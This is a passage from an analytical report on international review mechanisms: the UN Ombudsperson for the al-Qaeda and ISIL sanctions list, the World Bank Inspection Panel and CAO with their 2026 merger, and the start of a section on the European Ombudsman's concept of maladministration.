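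The Ombudsperson then holds a two-month dialogue with the petitioner, which he can extend by another two months. He puts questions to the petitioner, passes on as much of the case against them as states allow, and usually travels to interview them. Malanjum considers these interviews critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. For security reasons, he could not contact one petitioner directly and spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead.

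The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report that analyses the information and recommends either delisting or keeping the name on the list, and presents it to the committee at a meeting. States outside the committee that supplied information may attend the presentation and comment, but they do not stay for the rest of the committee's consideration. The petitioner does not attend the meeting.

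The Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) and its next report, the Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), give the dates for five recent cases:

| Case | Petition sent to the committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Refused the same day |
| 107, Yassine Chekkouri | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 21 June 2024 | Delisted 23 August 2024 |
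| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Refused the same day |
| 109, Lionel Dumont | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | Delisted 21 February 2025 |
| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Refused the same day |

In all five cases the Ombudsperson took ten months to submit his report, the most that the two periods and their extensions allow. The committee then took two and a half to four months to decide, so the whole procedure lasted twelve and a half to fourteen months, not counting the time before he accepted the petition. The sanctions remained in force throughout. After Chekkouri's delisting, the UN Security Council announced that the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo no longer applied to him.

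### Reverse consensus and referral to the Security Council

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the sanctions list, it stays unless all fifteen committee members agree to remove it. If he recommends delisting, the sanctions on that person end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep them. This rule is called reverse consensus. The sixty-day period explains why Chekkouri and Dumont were delisted about two months after the reports on their cases were presented.

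A member that opposes a delisting but cannot persuade the other fourteen can ask the committee's chair to refer the case to the Security Council, and the sanctions stay in force until the Council decides. The same fifteen states sit on both bodies, but under the Council's voting rules a resolution to delist needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

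Suppose that the Ombudsperson recommends delisting a businessman. The outcome depends on how the members divide and which rule applies:

| How the fifteen members divide | Ordinary consensus (before 2011) | Reverse consensus | After referral to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| All want to keep him on the list | Stays | Stays | No member would need a referral |
| Fourteen want to keep him, one wants to delist | Stays | Comes off after sixty days | Stays, with one vote out of the nine he needs |
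| One elected member wants to keep him, fourteen want to delist | Stays | Comes off after sixty days | Comes off, with fourteen votes |
| One permanent member wants to keep him, fourteen want to delist | Stays | Comes off after sixty days | Stays, because of the veto |

Referral therefore restores the veto that the permanent members lost under reverse consensus. Under the old rule, a member of the closed committee could keep someone on the list indefinitely simply by not agreeing to remove them. A government that uses the veto after a referral has to oppose the Ombudsperson's report in a Council vote, which is much more conspicuous.

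There is no publicly known case of the committee overruling a recommendation to delist, or of a member referring one to the Council. Outsiders cannot be certain that the committee has never overruled one, because the office never names petitioners whose requests fail and its comprehensive reports are confidential. A Council vote would be harder to hide. The lack of known cases could also mean that Ombudspersons avoid recommendations that would provoke a referral. Nothing in the published reports suggests this, but an unbroken run of accepted recommendations would not rule it out.

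Critics wanted governments to have no say after the Ombudsperson had decided. The Charity & Security Network notes that Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, published a report on the system's deficiencies in September 2012. He recommended that the committee accept the Ombudsperson's findings as final. The Council has never agreed to this, but in practice the default rule has probably made the Ombudsperson's recommendations nearly final, at least when no permanent member cares enough to force a vote. In the Mundra complaint, CAO could also only recommend, but IFC could reject its findings by doing nothing, whereas a government that wants to reject the Ombudsperson's recommendation has to act.

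### The test for staying on the list

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is currently sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A state can meet this test far more easily than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A state defending a listing does not have to prove any crime, and it can rely on intelligence that a criminal court would refuse to hear.

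The word "now" makes the test harder when the evidence is old. Suppose a man went to prison fifteen years ago for sending money to an al-Qaeda cell, served his sentence and has had no contact with the group since. His conviction is strong evidence that he was associated with the group then, but weak evidence that he still is. An acquittal would not settle the matter either, because evidence too weak to convict someone may still be credible enough for a listing. Malanjum wrote in his September 2024 report that court judgments are relevant but not decisive. He examines the information behind them alongside the petitioner's explanations and everything else he has gathered.

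Malanjum may conclude that the information does not show that the petitioner ever had a link to al-Qaeda or ISIL. He thinks this is to be expected, because the committee does not hear from people when it first lists them. Even then, he does not rule that the original listing was wrong. He makes no assumptions about what the committee knew at the time, and bases his analysis only on the information he collects during the petition.

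Because the review starts afresh, a petitioner can rely on events since the listing, and a state can defend the listing with information that its original case did not include. In the EU courts, by contrast, the authority has to defend the reasons it gave. The Ombudsperson also cannot annul a listing retroactively, a remedy the European Court of Justice thought a listed person should be able to get. Someone who leaves the list after ten years gets no finding that those years on the list were unlawful, and no compensation.

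The Ombudsperson's report assesses the strength of the committee's published reasons for the listing, known as the narrative summary. Malanjum repeatedly recommended that the committee consider updating the summaries in light of his reports. If it does not, a petitioner who fails may have to answer the same discredited allegation in the next petition. The five permanent members can then consult his earlier reports, but the elected members and the petitioner's own state do not necessarily have access to them.

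### Classified information and states that do not answer

The Ombudsperson cannot order a state to hand over information. Some states have agreed in advance how they will share classified information and what the comprehensive report can reveal about it. By September 2024 the office had 22 such agreements or arrangements, plus one for a single occasion, while the UN had 193 members. It had added none by March 2025. Without an agreement, the Ombudsperson has to negotiate these terms while the deadlines are running. Some states will share sensitive material only in person, so he also needs money to travel to their capitals.

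Resolution 2734 confirms that the Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality restrictions a state places on the information it supplies. Unlike an EU judge, the Ombudsperson cannot overrule a claim of secrecy, and can at most give less weight to an allegation that the petitioner had no chance to answer.

Since the 2024 resolution, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the comprehensive report instead of a summary, whether or not they succeed. Malanjum called this a nearly complete overview of the information. The copy arrives only after the committee has decided, so an unsuccessful petitioner can use it only to prepare another request.

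States often fail to reply to the Ombudsperson. In the two cases the committee decided between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not answer him at all. Four states told him during those months that they had no information. Even states that had proposed a name for the sanctions list sometimes sent only their position on the delisting request, with no evidence. Cooperation improved in the following half-year, when only one state failed to answer in three completed cases. Malanjum described the information from the committee's own experts in the four cases then under review as "not extensive".

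The deadlines apply whether or not states reply, and the Ombudsperson decides on the information he has. If the state behind the listing does not reply, this should favour a petitioner who has given a credible account. Malanjum holds that once the petitioner has responded, the states that want to keep the listing must counter that response, or at least explain why the narrative summary is still valid. The European Court of Justice placed a similar burden of proof on the EU authority in Kadi's case. But a government that does not reply may also hold documents that would clear the petitioner, and the Ombudsperson cannot find out whether it does.

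### How often petitions succeed

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 entities had left the list. Six months earlier the totals had been 111 accepted, 102 decided, 71 granted and 31 refused.

The overall success rate of 69 per cent conceals a steep decline. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) reported 16 refusals in the first 73 decisions, and the Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) reported 23 in 88. Subtracting each total from the next gives the results for each period:

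| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To August 2017 | 73 | 57 | 16 | 78% |
| August 2017 to December 2021 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| December 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The most likely explanation is that the easiest cases came first. Many early petitioners were listed in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the committee added names on very little information. Some later petitions came from people who had already failed once. Successive Ombudspersons may also have applied the test more strictly, but there are too few cases from the later periods to tell.

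These percentages are poor estimates of how many names on the list lack a proper basis. Someone who still fights for ISIL is unlikely to petition the UN, and other people may have a strong case but not know the office exists. Malanjum thought poor awareness could explain the low number of applications, and he went to South-East Asia to publicise the procedure. He received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024. A lawyer assisted the petitioner in 64 of the 112 cases, and people who cannot find one may be less likely to apply.

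Some of the strongest candidates for delisting also do not need the Ombudsperson, since a government's support remains a faster way off the list than a petition. In November 2025 the Security Council itself removed Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had once led an al-Qaeda affiliate. The committee had already delisted four other people before the Ombudsperson's procedure in their cases was complete.

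### The Ombudsperson's contract, budget and staff

The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson in consultation with the committee. Under resolution 2734, the Ombudsperson must act independently and neither seek nor receive instructions from any government. Malanjum would not tell states which way he was leaning before he submitted a report. He wrote that they should not try to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome, which suggests that some had tried.

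The Ombudsperson's terms of employment give him much less protection than a judge has. He works on a consultant's contract, which depends on approval of the UN's budget. In March 2025 Malanjum reported that his position had become more uncertain because the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. The office is also temporary. The Council extended its mandate for 36 months in 2024 and will have to decide in 2027 whether to renew a body that reviews the work of the Council's own committee.

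The office's staff belong to the UN Secretariat. Malanjum acknowledged in September 2024 that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage them, but he said that the office still lacked full autonomy and that the measures so far had not solved the structural problem. He also worried about who would protect the staff's independence while the post was empty, as there is no deputy. The post was vacant from August 2017 until July 2018, and the United Nations' *Historical Guide of the Ombudsperson Process* lists an "update" for February 2018 instead of the usual report. During a vacancy, nobody can make a recommendation, so petitioners have to wait.

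Malanjum had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness, as well as meetings with the authorities, after the Secretariat told him it had no funds for the trip. The committee granted him an exceptional two-month extension, and he travelled once money became available. He did not think the delay had made the procedure unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent. Shortages also slowed translation, so he took longer to decide whether to accept a petition and the committee waited longer for his reports in the UN's six official languages.

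Malanjum's predecessor, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, was also dissatisfied. According to the American Society of International Law, he raised concerns in his February 2020 report about the independence of the review and the fairness of both his own procedure and the original listing decision. He also criticised the committee for a lack of continuity and of "rational, case-specific discourse regarding grounds for delisting". He left at the end of 2021. Malanjum submitted his resignation on 4 March 2025, effective 1 October, and gave no reason for it in his report that month. He said the long notice would give the Secretariat time to find a successor without a gap.

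These complaints concern the office's dependence on people who have an interest in its decisions. They include no claim that a government dictated a recommendation. Member states could weaken the office considerably by delaying its budget or an appointment, without interfering in any case.

### The 2026 deadlock over committee chairs

Each sanctions committee relies on its chair to call meetings and manage requests for listing and delisting. The members of the Security Council choose the chairs of all their committees as a single package, so a dispute over one committee can leave them all without chairs, as happened in 2026. The *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, traces the deadlock mainly to the committee on Iran. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that UN sanctions on Iran came back into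 force in 2025. China and Russia reject this and do not recognise the committee.

Colombia proposed filling the Iran post separately, but this made China and Russia uncomfortable because the Iran committee would still have had to meet. By 19 August, the deadlock had lasted a record eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The underlying dispute continued, and on 17 September China and Russia ended the mandate for independent monitoring of the Iran sanctions (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

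In the meantime the Council's president, who changes every month, carried out the chairs' most urgent duties. In February the president signed the letter at the front of the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) for the al-Qaeda and ISIL committee, "in the absence of a Chair". The committee could still change its list, and it removed a Syrian group, the Al-Nusrah Front, in February and added two Iraqis in March, according to Security Council Report (2026). But some members apparently did not want the presidents to do more than the minimum, because normal business would have reduced the pressure for a deal.

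There is no public evidence that the deadlock delayed an Ombudsperson's case. Security Council Report describes missed briefings and a backlog of work on children in armed conflict, but mentions no delisting petitions. A United Nations document list (2026) includes an Ombudsperson's report covering 16 December 2025 to 14 July 2026, so the office was working for at least part of the deadlock.

A similar but shorter dispute in 2025 allows a rough comparison. The members did not agree on chairs until 29 May, the date of the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025). Dumont still came off the list in February, and the committee heard the Ombudsperson's presentation in case 111 in March, 85 days after he submitted his report. In the four earlier cases, when the committee had a chair, the wait ranged from 56 to 101 days. The missing chair therefore made no visible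 difference to these two petitions.

The procedure could still fail in a longer dispute. The sixty days for reverse consensus begin only when the committee finishes considering a report, so a president who declined to schedule the presentation could hold up a delisting without casting a vote. Presidents have already refused tasks for political reasons. In May 2026 China chose not to circulate a report on the Iran committee's work, and Colombia circulated it after taking over in June.

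### The focal point for other sanctions lists

The Ombudsperson covers only one sanctions list, so Al-Dulimi, whose assets Switzerland froze under the sanctions on Iraq, could not have used the office even after 2009. People on the UN's other lists, including those for the Taliban, Libya and North Korea, have to apply to the focal point in the UN Secretariat.

The Security Council's reasons for giving only the al-Qaeda list an Ombudsperson are mainly political. That list named private individuals all over the world and had no obvious end date, and defeats in the European courts gave the Council a strong motive to improve its procedures. Most other lists concern a particular conflict or government, and the Council can offer to lift sanctions on officials or commanders in return for concessions. An Ombudsperson who removed names on the evidence alone would weaken that bargaining position. This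 argument makes sense for a serving general, but it is much weaker for a trader who says he was misidentified, since he has no concessions to offer. A group of like-minded states has campaigned for fairer procedures across the UN's lists, but it has not persuaded the Council to give them all an Ombudsperson.

The Council strengthened the focal point in July 2024 with resolution 2744. The focal point can now deal directly with petitioners and gather information from states and other sources for the committee concerned, and petitioners should receive reasons for the decision. But the focal point does not recommend an outcome, and the committee still removes a name from its list only if every member agrees. The focal point's powers are roughly those the Ombudsperson had in 2010, but it has no separate office to protect its independence.

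### The six features of the Ombudsperson model

The office's clearest advantage over the EU courts is speed. Kadi's case took more than eleven years to reach a final judgment there, while a petition to the Ombudsperson now takes a little over a year.

| Feature | The Ombudsperson and the al-Qaeda and ISIL list |
|---|---|
| Who may complain | A person or entity on this list, without a government's help; people on other UN lists have only the focal point |
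| What evidence the reviewer sees | What states volunteer, including classified material under 22 arrangements; public sources; the petitioner's account, usually with an interview |
| How closely it looks | A fresh review of whether there is now sufficient information for a reasonable and credible basis; no ruling on the original decision |
| What its finding does | A recommendation to delist takes effect after sixty days unless all fifteen members reject it or one refers it to the Security Council |
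| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | Twelve and a half to fourteen months in five recent cases; no suspensive effect |
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | The UN Secretary-General appoints, in consultation with the committee; the UN budget pays for a consultant's contract |

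## The World Bank Inspection Panel and compliance with an organization's own rules

The World Bank's Inspection Panel examines whether the Bank followed its own policies on a project, and whether people suffered harm because it did not, a process called compliance review. The Panel's three members investigate projects for which the Bank lends to governments, but they cannot stop a project, award compensation or recommend a remedy. CAO, which handled the Mundra complaint, does similar work on the Bank Group's dealings with private companies. In June 2026 the Group's Boards decided to merge the two bodies.

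### The Narmada dam and the creation of the Panel

In the 1980s the World Bank agreed to help finance the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, whose reservoir would displace a very large number of people. A protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, campaigned against the dam. In 1992 an independent commission appointed by the Bank found that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993. On 22 September that year the Bank's Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, created the Inspection Panel, which began work in 1994. According to IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), it was the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organization.

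In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer, a campaigner who wrote his doctorate on the Panel, describes it as a political concession that communities extracted from the Bank, and says the Bank's management and several member states never fully accepted it. The concession was probably easier to make because the directors had the Panel test the Bank against its own policies. This avoided submitting the Bank to any outside law and kept the Panel from judging borrowing governments.

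### What the Panel has to find

Under the resolution that now governs the Panel (World Bank, 2025), the test is whether the Bank seriously failed to follow its operational policies and procedures in designing, appraising or supervising a project, and whether this failure wholly or partly caused a "material adverse effect". Guidance notes and good-practice notes do not count as policies.

Suppose the Bank finances a reservoir, and Bank policy requires a plan to resettle families before the water rises. If staff approve the project without checking the plan and 200 families lose their farms, the Panel should find both a breach and harm. If staff did everything the policy required and the families still lost their farms, the Panel notes that the Bank did not cause the harm and goes no further. A village that never receives the irrigation water it was promised also has no case if it is no worse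 off than it would have been without the project.

Compliance review has practical advantages. Staff can read the standard in advance, and the reviewer does not have to decide whether a project such as a dam was a good idea. But the organization under review also writes the standard, so it can leave a subject out of its policies or later deny that a policy covers it.

### The path of a complaint

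Any two or more people with a common concern can complain to the Panel if they live in the country where the project is. A local representative can act for them, but a foreign one needs the Board's agreement. Complainants can keep their names confidential. They must first have raised the problem with the Bank's management, and for projects approved since September 2020 they must complain no later than 15 months after the loan's closing date. The Panel does not hear disputes over contracts, and cases against companies that the Bank accuses of fraud go to a separate body, the World Bank Sanctions Board.

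The time limits below come from the resolution and the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025).

| Stage | Time limit | What can stop or weaken the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel registers the complaint | 15 business days | The Board's eligibility rules |
| Management responds | 21 business days | Management can offer remedial measures, which may persuade the Panel to defer or drop the case |
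| The Panel recommends for or against an investigation | 21 business days | The Panel must consult the Bank's own lawyers on the Bank's rights and obligations |
| The Board decides | 10 business days if no director objects | Any director can force a discussion of whether the complaint is eligible |
| The Dispute Resolution Service offers mediation | 30 business days for an answer, then up to 12 months, or 18 if both sides agree | A settlement with the borrowing government ends the case on the issues it covers, with no finding about the Bank |
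| The Panel investigates | Six weeks to publish a plan, then a target of six months | The government must consent to site visits |
| Management proposes an action plan | Six weeks | Management writes the plan, and the government must agree to its own part |
| The Board decides on the plan | None | The Board can decline to approve it |
| Management carries out the plan | Set in the plan | Management monitors itself unless the Board approves an independent check |

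If the two sides decline mediation and everyone keeps to these limits and targets, the action plan reaches the Board after about thirteen months. A failed mediation can add a year and a half. The project continues in the meantime, because the Panel has no authority to delay it. If the Panel sees a risk of imminent or irreversible harm, it can only alert the Board and senior management.

The Board votes on whether to investigate, but the resolution gives the directors little discretion. If the Panel recommends an investigation, they must authorize it without judging the merits, and they may discuss only the eligibility criteria. The Panel announced that in April 2026 the directors had followed its recommendations to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest emissions project in Indonesia.

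Management has more influence after the investigation. The complainants receive a table of the findings and can read the full report at the Bank's local office for two working days. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not copy or photograph anything. Management then consults them on the action plan. The Panel may tell the Board whether that consultation was adequate, but the resolution forbids the directors to ask for its opinion on the rest of the plan. The directors therefore vote without hearing whether the Panel thinks the plan would repair the harm.

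The Panel does not automatically check whether management keeps its promises. It first answers eight yes-or-no questions about the case, such as whether redress is urgent and whether the complainants risk retaliation. It recommends a check with a site visit if six or more answers are yes, a review of documents if three to five are, and no check if fewer than three are. The Board then decides. Its directors can also overrule the Panel's reading of the resolution, since they have the authority to interpret it.

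### Uganda and Tanzania

In Uganda, residents along a road that the Bank was financing complained in 2014 and 2015, alleging among other things that construction workers had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, before the Panel had reported. In 2016, the Panel found serious failures in how the Bank had prepared and supervised the project. The Bank supported emergency help for the girls and appointed a task force on gender-based violence. According to HR Asia's *Task Force recommends steps to tackle gender-based violence in World Bank-supported projects*, the task force called for clear guidance, a protocol for reporting incidents, and an internal evaluation after four years.

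A complaint from Tanzania followed a similar course. In 2023, people living near Ruaha National Park alleged evictions and violence by rangers in connection with REGROW, a Bank-financed tourism and conservation project. The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, and the project ended that November. The Board considered the Panel's findings only in April 2025, when it approved an action plan that relied largely on supporting livelihoods around the park.

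In both countries, the complaint and the publicity did more than the finding to end the project. A cancellation protects people from further harm financed by the Bank, but it also removes the Bank's main means of making a government repair the damage. CAO had the same problem at Mundra after the power company repaid its loan.

### Whether complaints bring remedy

Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* counted 128 complaints, with the 36th investigation under way. According to IPS, the Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, which works out to seven or eight a year since its 25th anniversary. The Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports that the Panel received eight complaints in the 2025 financial year and registered six.

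These are small numbers for a bank that lends worldwide. The best recent assessment is the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), by a task force of outside experts whom the Boards engaged to advise on a merger. The task force found that the Panel handles fewer cases relative to its bank's portfolio than comparable bodies do, and that its entry rules are more complex and restrictive. Many affected people do not know that the Bank is funding a project, and borrowers don't have to tell them that the Panel exists. The Panel sees itself as a last resort and worries that easier entry would overwhelm it with the hundreds of complaints a year that the Bank's internal grievance service now handles. The task force disagreed, reasoning that people who are content with the internal service have no reason to leave it.

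Critics say the Panel's findings seldom lead to remedy. The Panel's limited powers make this plausible, and some direct evidence supports it. One complainant told the task force that the action plan had not resolved the problems that mattered most to the community, and the task force described this as a frequent comment from civil society groups. Management has reported to the Board on its action plans twice a year since 2016. The Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) makes the latest report public, but the report is management's own account of its work.

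The Panel's defenders reply that its main effect is on staff, who take more care because somebody may investigate them. The task force found that several Panel cases had led the Bank to improve how it manages environmental and social harm, such as by adopting measures against gender-based violence after the Uganda case. This suggests that the Bank learns from its failures, but it doesn't show that staff are more careful on projects that nobody complains about. Showing that would require comparing similar projects with and without the threat of review, which the task force did not do. It looked closely at nine cases from the three bodies, interviewed participants, and described its assessment as mainly qualitative.

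Both sides may be right, because an organization can become more careful over the years in response to complaints and still not compensate the people who made them.

### The powers of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman

CAO opened in 1999 and covers the IFC and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures private investments. It has wider powers and a larger caseload than the Panel.

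| | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
| Can start an investigation without a complaint | No | Yes |
| Needs the Board's approval to investigate | Yes | No |
| Can recommend remedies | No | Yes |
| Monitors the action plan | Only if the Board approves | Yes |
| Who mediates | A separate service, once the Board has authorized an investigation | CAO |
| Open cases, 2026 financial year | 10 | 46, including 18 in monitoring |
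| Budget, 2026 financial year | $5.36 million | $15.15 million |

The power to start a case is useful where people are too frightened to complain, as the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* points out. Mediation is CAO's most popular service. In surveys covering 23 mediated cases between 2017 and 2024, community members and companies both rated the process and its outcome at about seven or eight out of ten. Participants were least satisfied with how long CAO's compliance investigations take.

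### The Cambodian microfinance case

A dispute over small loans in Cambodia showed that these wider powers do little to protect a finding that the Board does not accept. In 2022, 18 borrowers complained that six lenders financed by the IFC had engaged in predatory and deceptive lending, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). In 2023 the IFC's management tried to stop the investigation by arguing that it fell outside CAO's mandate, but later withdrew the objection.

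In October 2025, CAO sent the Board its report, which concluded that the IFC had broken its environmental and social policies when it vetted and supervised these investments, and that this had harmed borrowers. Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson, two advocates for affected communities, describe lost land and livelihoods, hunger, a higher risk of suicide, and threats of retaliation in *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (TriplePundit, 2026). Management replied that the policies CAO had applied do not cover microfinance.

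On 23 June 2026, the IFC's Board agreed with management that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC 2026). It nevertheless approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the harm to the 18 complainants. The IFC is to hire a local facilitator to help them seek easier loan terms, such as restructured debt, deferred payments or adjusted interest. The IFC will also help them use Cambodia's existing complaint and mediation services, and support the creation of a financial ombudsman there. CAO will monitor the plan.

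CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her departure on 25 June, the day after the Board published its statement, and linked it to the Board's decision (Ferretti, 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*). On 6 July CAO (2026) reported that the Board had told it to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda, and to accept no new ones for the time being. The Board had also told CAO to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help instead of an investigation. When the directors next update the IFC's policies, they will decide whether to cover consumer protection in microfinance.

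The Board's position has some merit, because the Board adopted the policies and a reviewer that reads new duties into them could bind an organization to rules its members never accepted. But the directors settled the question only after an adverse finding, and almost three years after management had dropped a similar objection. They could have let the finding stand and clarified the policy for future loans, but they decided the case in favour of the organization they govern. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) called this the failure of a critical test of accountability.

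The Cambodian borrowers lost the finding but should get some help, so they may still do better than the fishing families at Mundra, whose finding stood while the IFC did nothing further about it. The loss matters most to other borrowers, who can no longer rely on the finding and can take a similar complaint within the World Bank Group only to the IFC's own management.

### The reforms of 2020 and 2025

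The Board had already redesigned the Panel twice in six years. On 8 September 2020 it created the World Bank Accountability Mechanism, which combined the Panel with a new Dispute Resolution Service. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* called the new mechanism a significant and controversial change. It gave complainants the option to mediate and more time to complain, and gave the Panel its limited power to check action plans. But the head of the new mechanism ran the mediation service and took over the Panel's administration, so someone with an interest in settlements controlled part of the investigators' resources.

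In January 2025 the Board abandoned this arrangement and made the Panel and the mediation service parallel bodies, each reporting to the directors. An external review in 2024 had also recommended simpler entry rules, but the Board did not change them. Complainants still cannot choose mediation until the Panel has recommended an investigation and the Board has approved it. The task force thought this order was poor practice, partly because people who have just heard that an investigation is justified may see little reason to negotiate.

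### The merger of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the Group's Boards approved a single Independent Accountability Mechanism to replace the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO. According to the World Bank Group (2026), it will handle compliance, mediation and advice under one director general, who will report to the Boards and have the rank of vice president.

The task force had found no crisis that required a merger. All three bodies were working effectively overall, and the most serious weaknesses lay in the Panel's rules and the late offer of mediation, which the Board could have changed without a merger. The task force argued for integration mainly because the rest of the World Bank Group is combining its public and private work. The same environmental staff may now have to answer to different reviewers depending on which arm provides the money. Complainants also struggle to tell the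 complaint offices apart.

Projects with several lenders are the strongest example of the difficulties caused by separate accountability mechanisms. Three accountability bodies, including one from the African Development Bank, had to mediate jointly over the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, which took considerable time and coordination. For a hydropower project in Bhutan financed by both the World Bank and the IFC, the Board chose the Panel as the only reviewer but allowed complaints to be filed within CAO's longer time limit. Amoako and Pearson object that this deprived communities of access to CAO. A single mechanism with one set of rules would avoid such improvised arrangements, though it would still have to apply the Bank's and the IFC's separate environmental policies.

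Civil society groups accepted some of this diagnosis but feared that the new body would adopt the weaker rules. In Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, Amoako pointed out that integration was not strictly needed and asked whether it would improve outcomes. Unlike the Panel, CAO can act on its own initiative and recommend remedies. If the Boards adopted the Panel's rules for everyone, people with complaints about the IFC would lose a reviewer with these powers, while adopting CAO's rules would give one to people with complaints about the Bank.

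The Boards have promised "non-regression", meaning protection will not fall below its present level, but they approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's policies. The Bretton Woods Project notes that they also disclosed the task force's final report only after the vote. Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, warned that the decision leaves it unclear whether investigators will be free of management's control. More than 50 groups asked the Boards to include civil society in choosing the new head, as CAO's policy already requires for its own head.

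The Boards then had to fill vacancies at the existing bodies. The World Bank (2026) put Sabine Bernabè, the head of its evaluation group, in temporary charge of the Dispute Resolution Service from 20 July. According to Dabang's *Nigeria's Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office* (2026), Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Panel, also became acting head of CAO. Both are to serve until the new director general arrives. In October the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) still described the accountability system and the IFC's safeguards as under review.

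The Boards had said in June that the merger would affect no active or pending case. Four weeks later CAO announced the suspension of its microfinance cases. The Board gave a reason other than the merger, so it did not strictly break the promise, but the episode shows that a guarantee about one reform offers little protection when the same directors can restrict the reviewer in other ways.

### The six features of the Panel model

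As individuals, the Panel's members are better protected than the UN Ombudsperson, who works on a consultant's contract. They serve a single five-year term, the Board can remove them only for cause, and they may never work for the World Bank Group afterwards. But their appointments last only as long as the inspection function, which the Board can alter or abolish by resolution, so the Board could end their appointments without cause.

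This power has not always worked against complainants. The 2020 reform gave them more time, and the 2025 reform removed a threat to the Panel's independence. The Bank also has a reason to use the power with restraint. The task force said that credible accountability bodies help support the institutions' legal immunities, and courts that look for "reasonable alternative means" might give less weight to a reviewer whose findings the Board can erase. This incentive is weak as long as most national courts examine the alternatives only lightly.

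| Feature | The Inspection Panel |
|---|---|
| Who may complain | Two or more affected people in the borrowing country, or their representative; the Board or, in serious cases, a single director can also ask for an investigation |
| What evidence the reviewer sees | All the Bank's project records and staff, the complainants and outside experts; site visits need the government's consent |
| How closely it looks | A full investigation of whether a serious breach of the Bank's own policies caused harm; no ruling on the borrower's conduct or the wisdom of the project |
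| What its finding does | Requires management to propose an action plan, which the Board may approve; the Panel recommends no remedy |
| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | About thirteen months to an action plan if every step is on time, and up to 18 more after a failed mediation; no suspensive effect |
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | The Board appoints members whom the Bank's president nominates; the Bank pays |

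## The European Ombudsman and inquiries into maladministration

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about the European Union's institutions and agencies, most often the European Commission. The institutions and agencies are free to reject its findings. Unlike the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which can assess only whether the Bank followed its own policies, the Ombudsman can also criticise an institution that followed its rules but acted unfairly, or find the rules themselves inadequate.

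### What counts as maladministration

Maladministration is poor or unfair administration, including failure to respect the law, fundamental rights or principles of good administration. Illegal conduct by an institution is therefore maladministration. For example, the law gives the Commission three months to draft a decision on whether a company may use a particularly dangerous chemical. The Commission took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026), and the Ombudsman found maladministration. Lawful conduct can also be maladministration. The Ombudsman made the same finding about a Commission case against Spain over airport noise, in which nothing appeared to have happened for three years, although no law sets a deadline for such cases.

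The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) explains why breaking an internal rule can be maladministration even if the rule is not legally binding. It is not always maladministration, because an institution may have a good reason to depart from the rule. The EU courts have held that an authority limits its own discretion when it publishes rules for its conduct, and cannot then depart from them without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. People also rely on such rules, for instance when they prepare for a public consultation. An institution that ignores its rules without sufficient explanation risks breaching the public's legitimate expectations, and therefore the principles of good administration.

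### The mandate and who may complain

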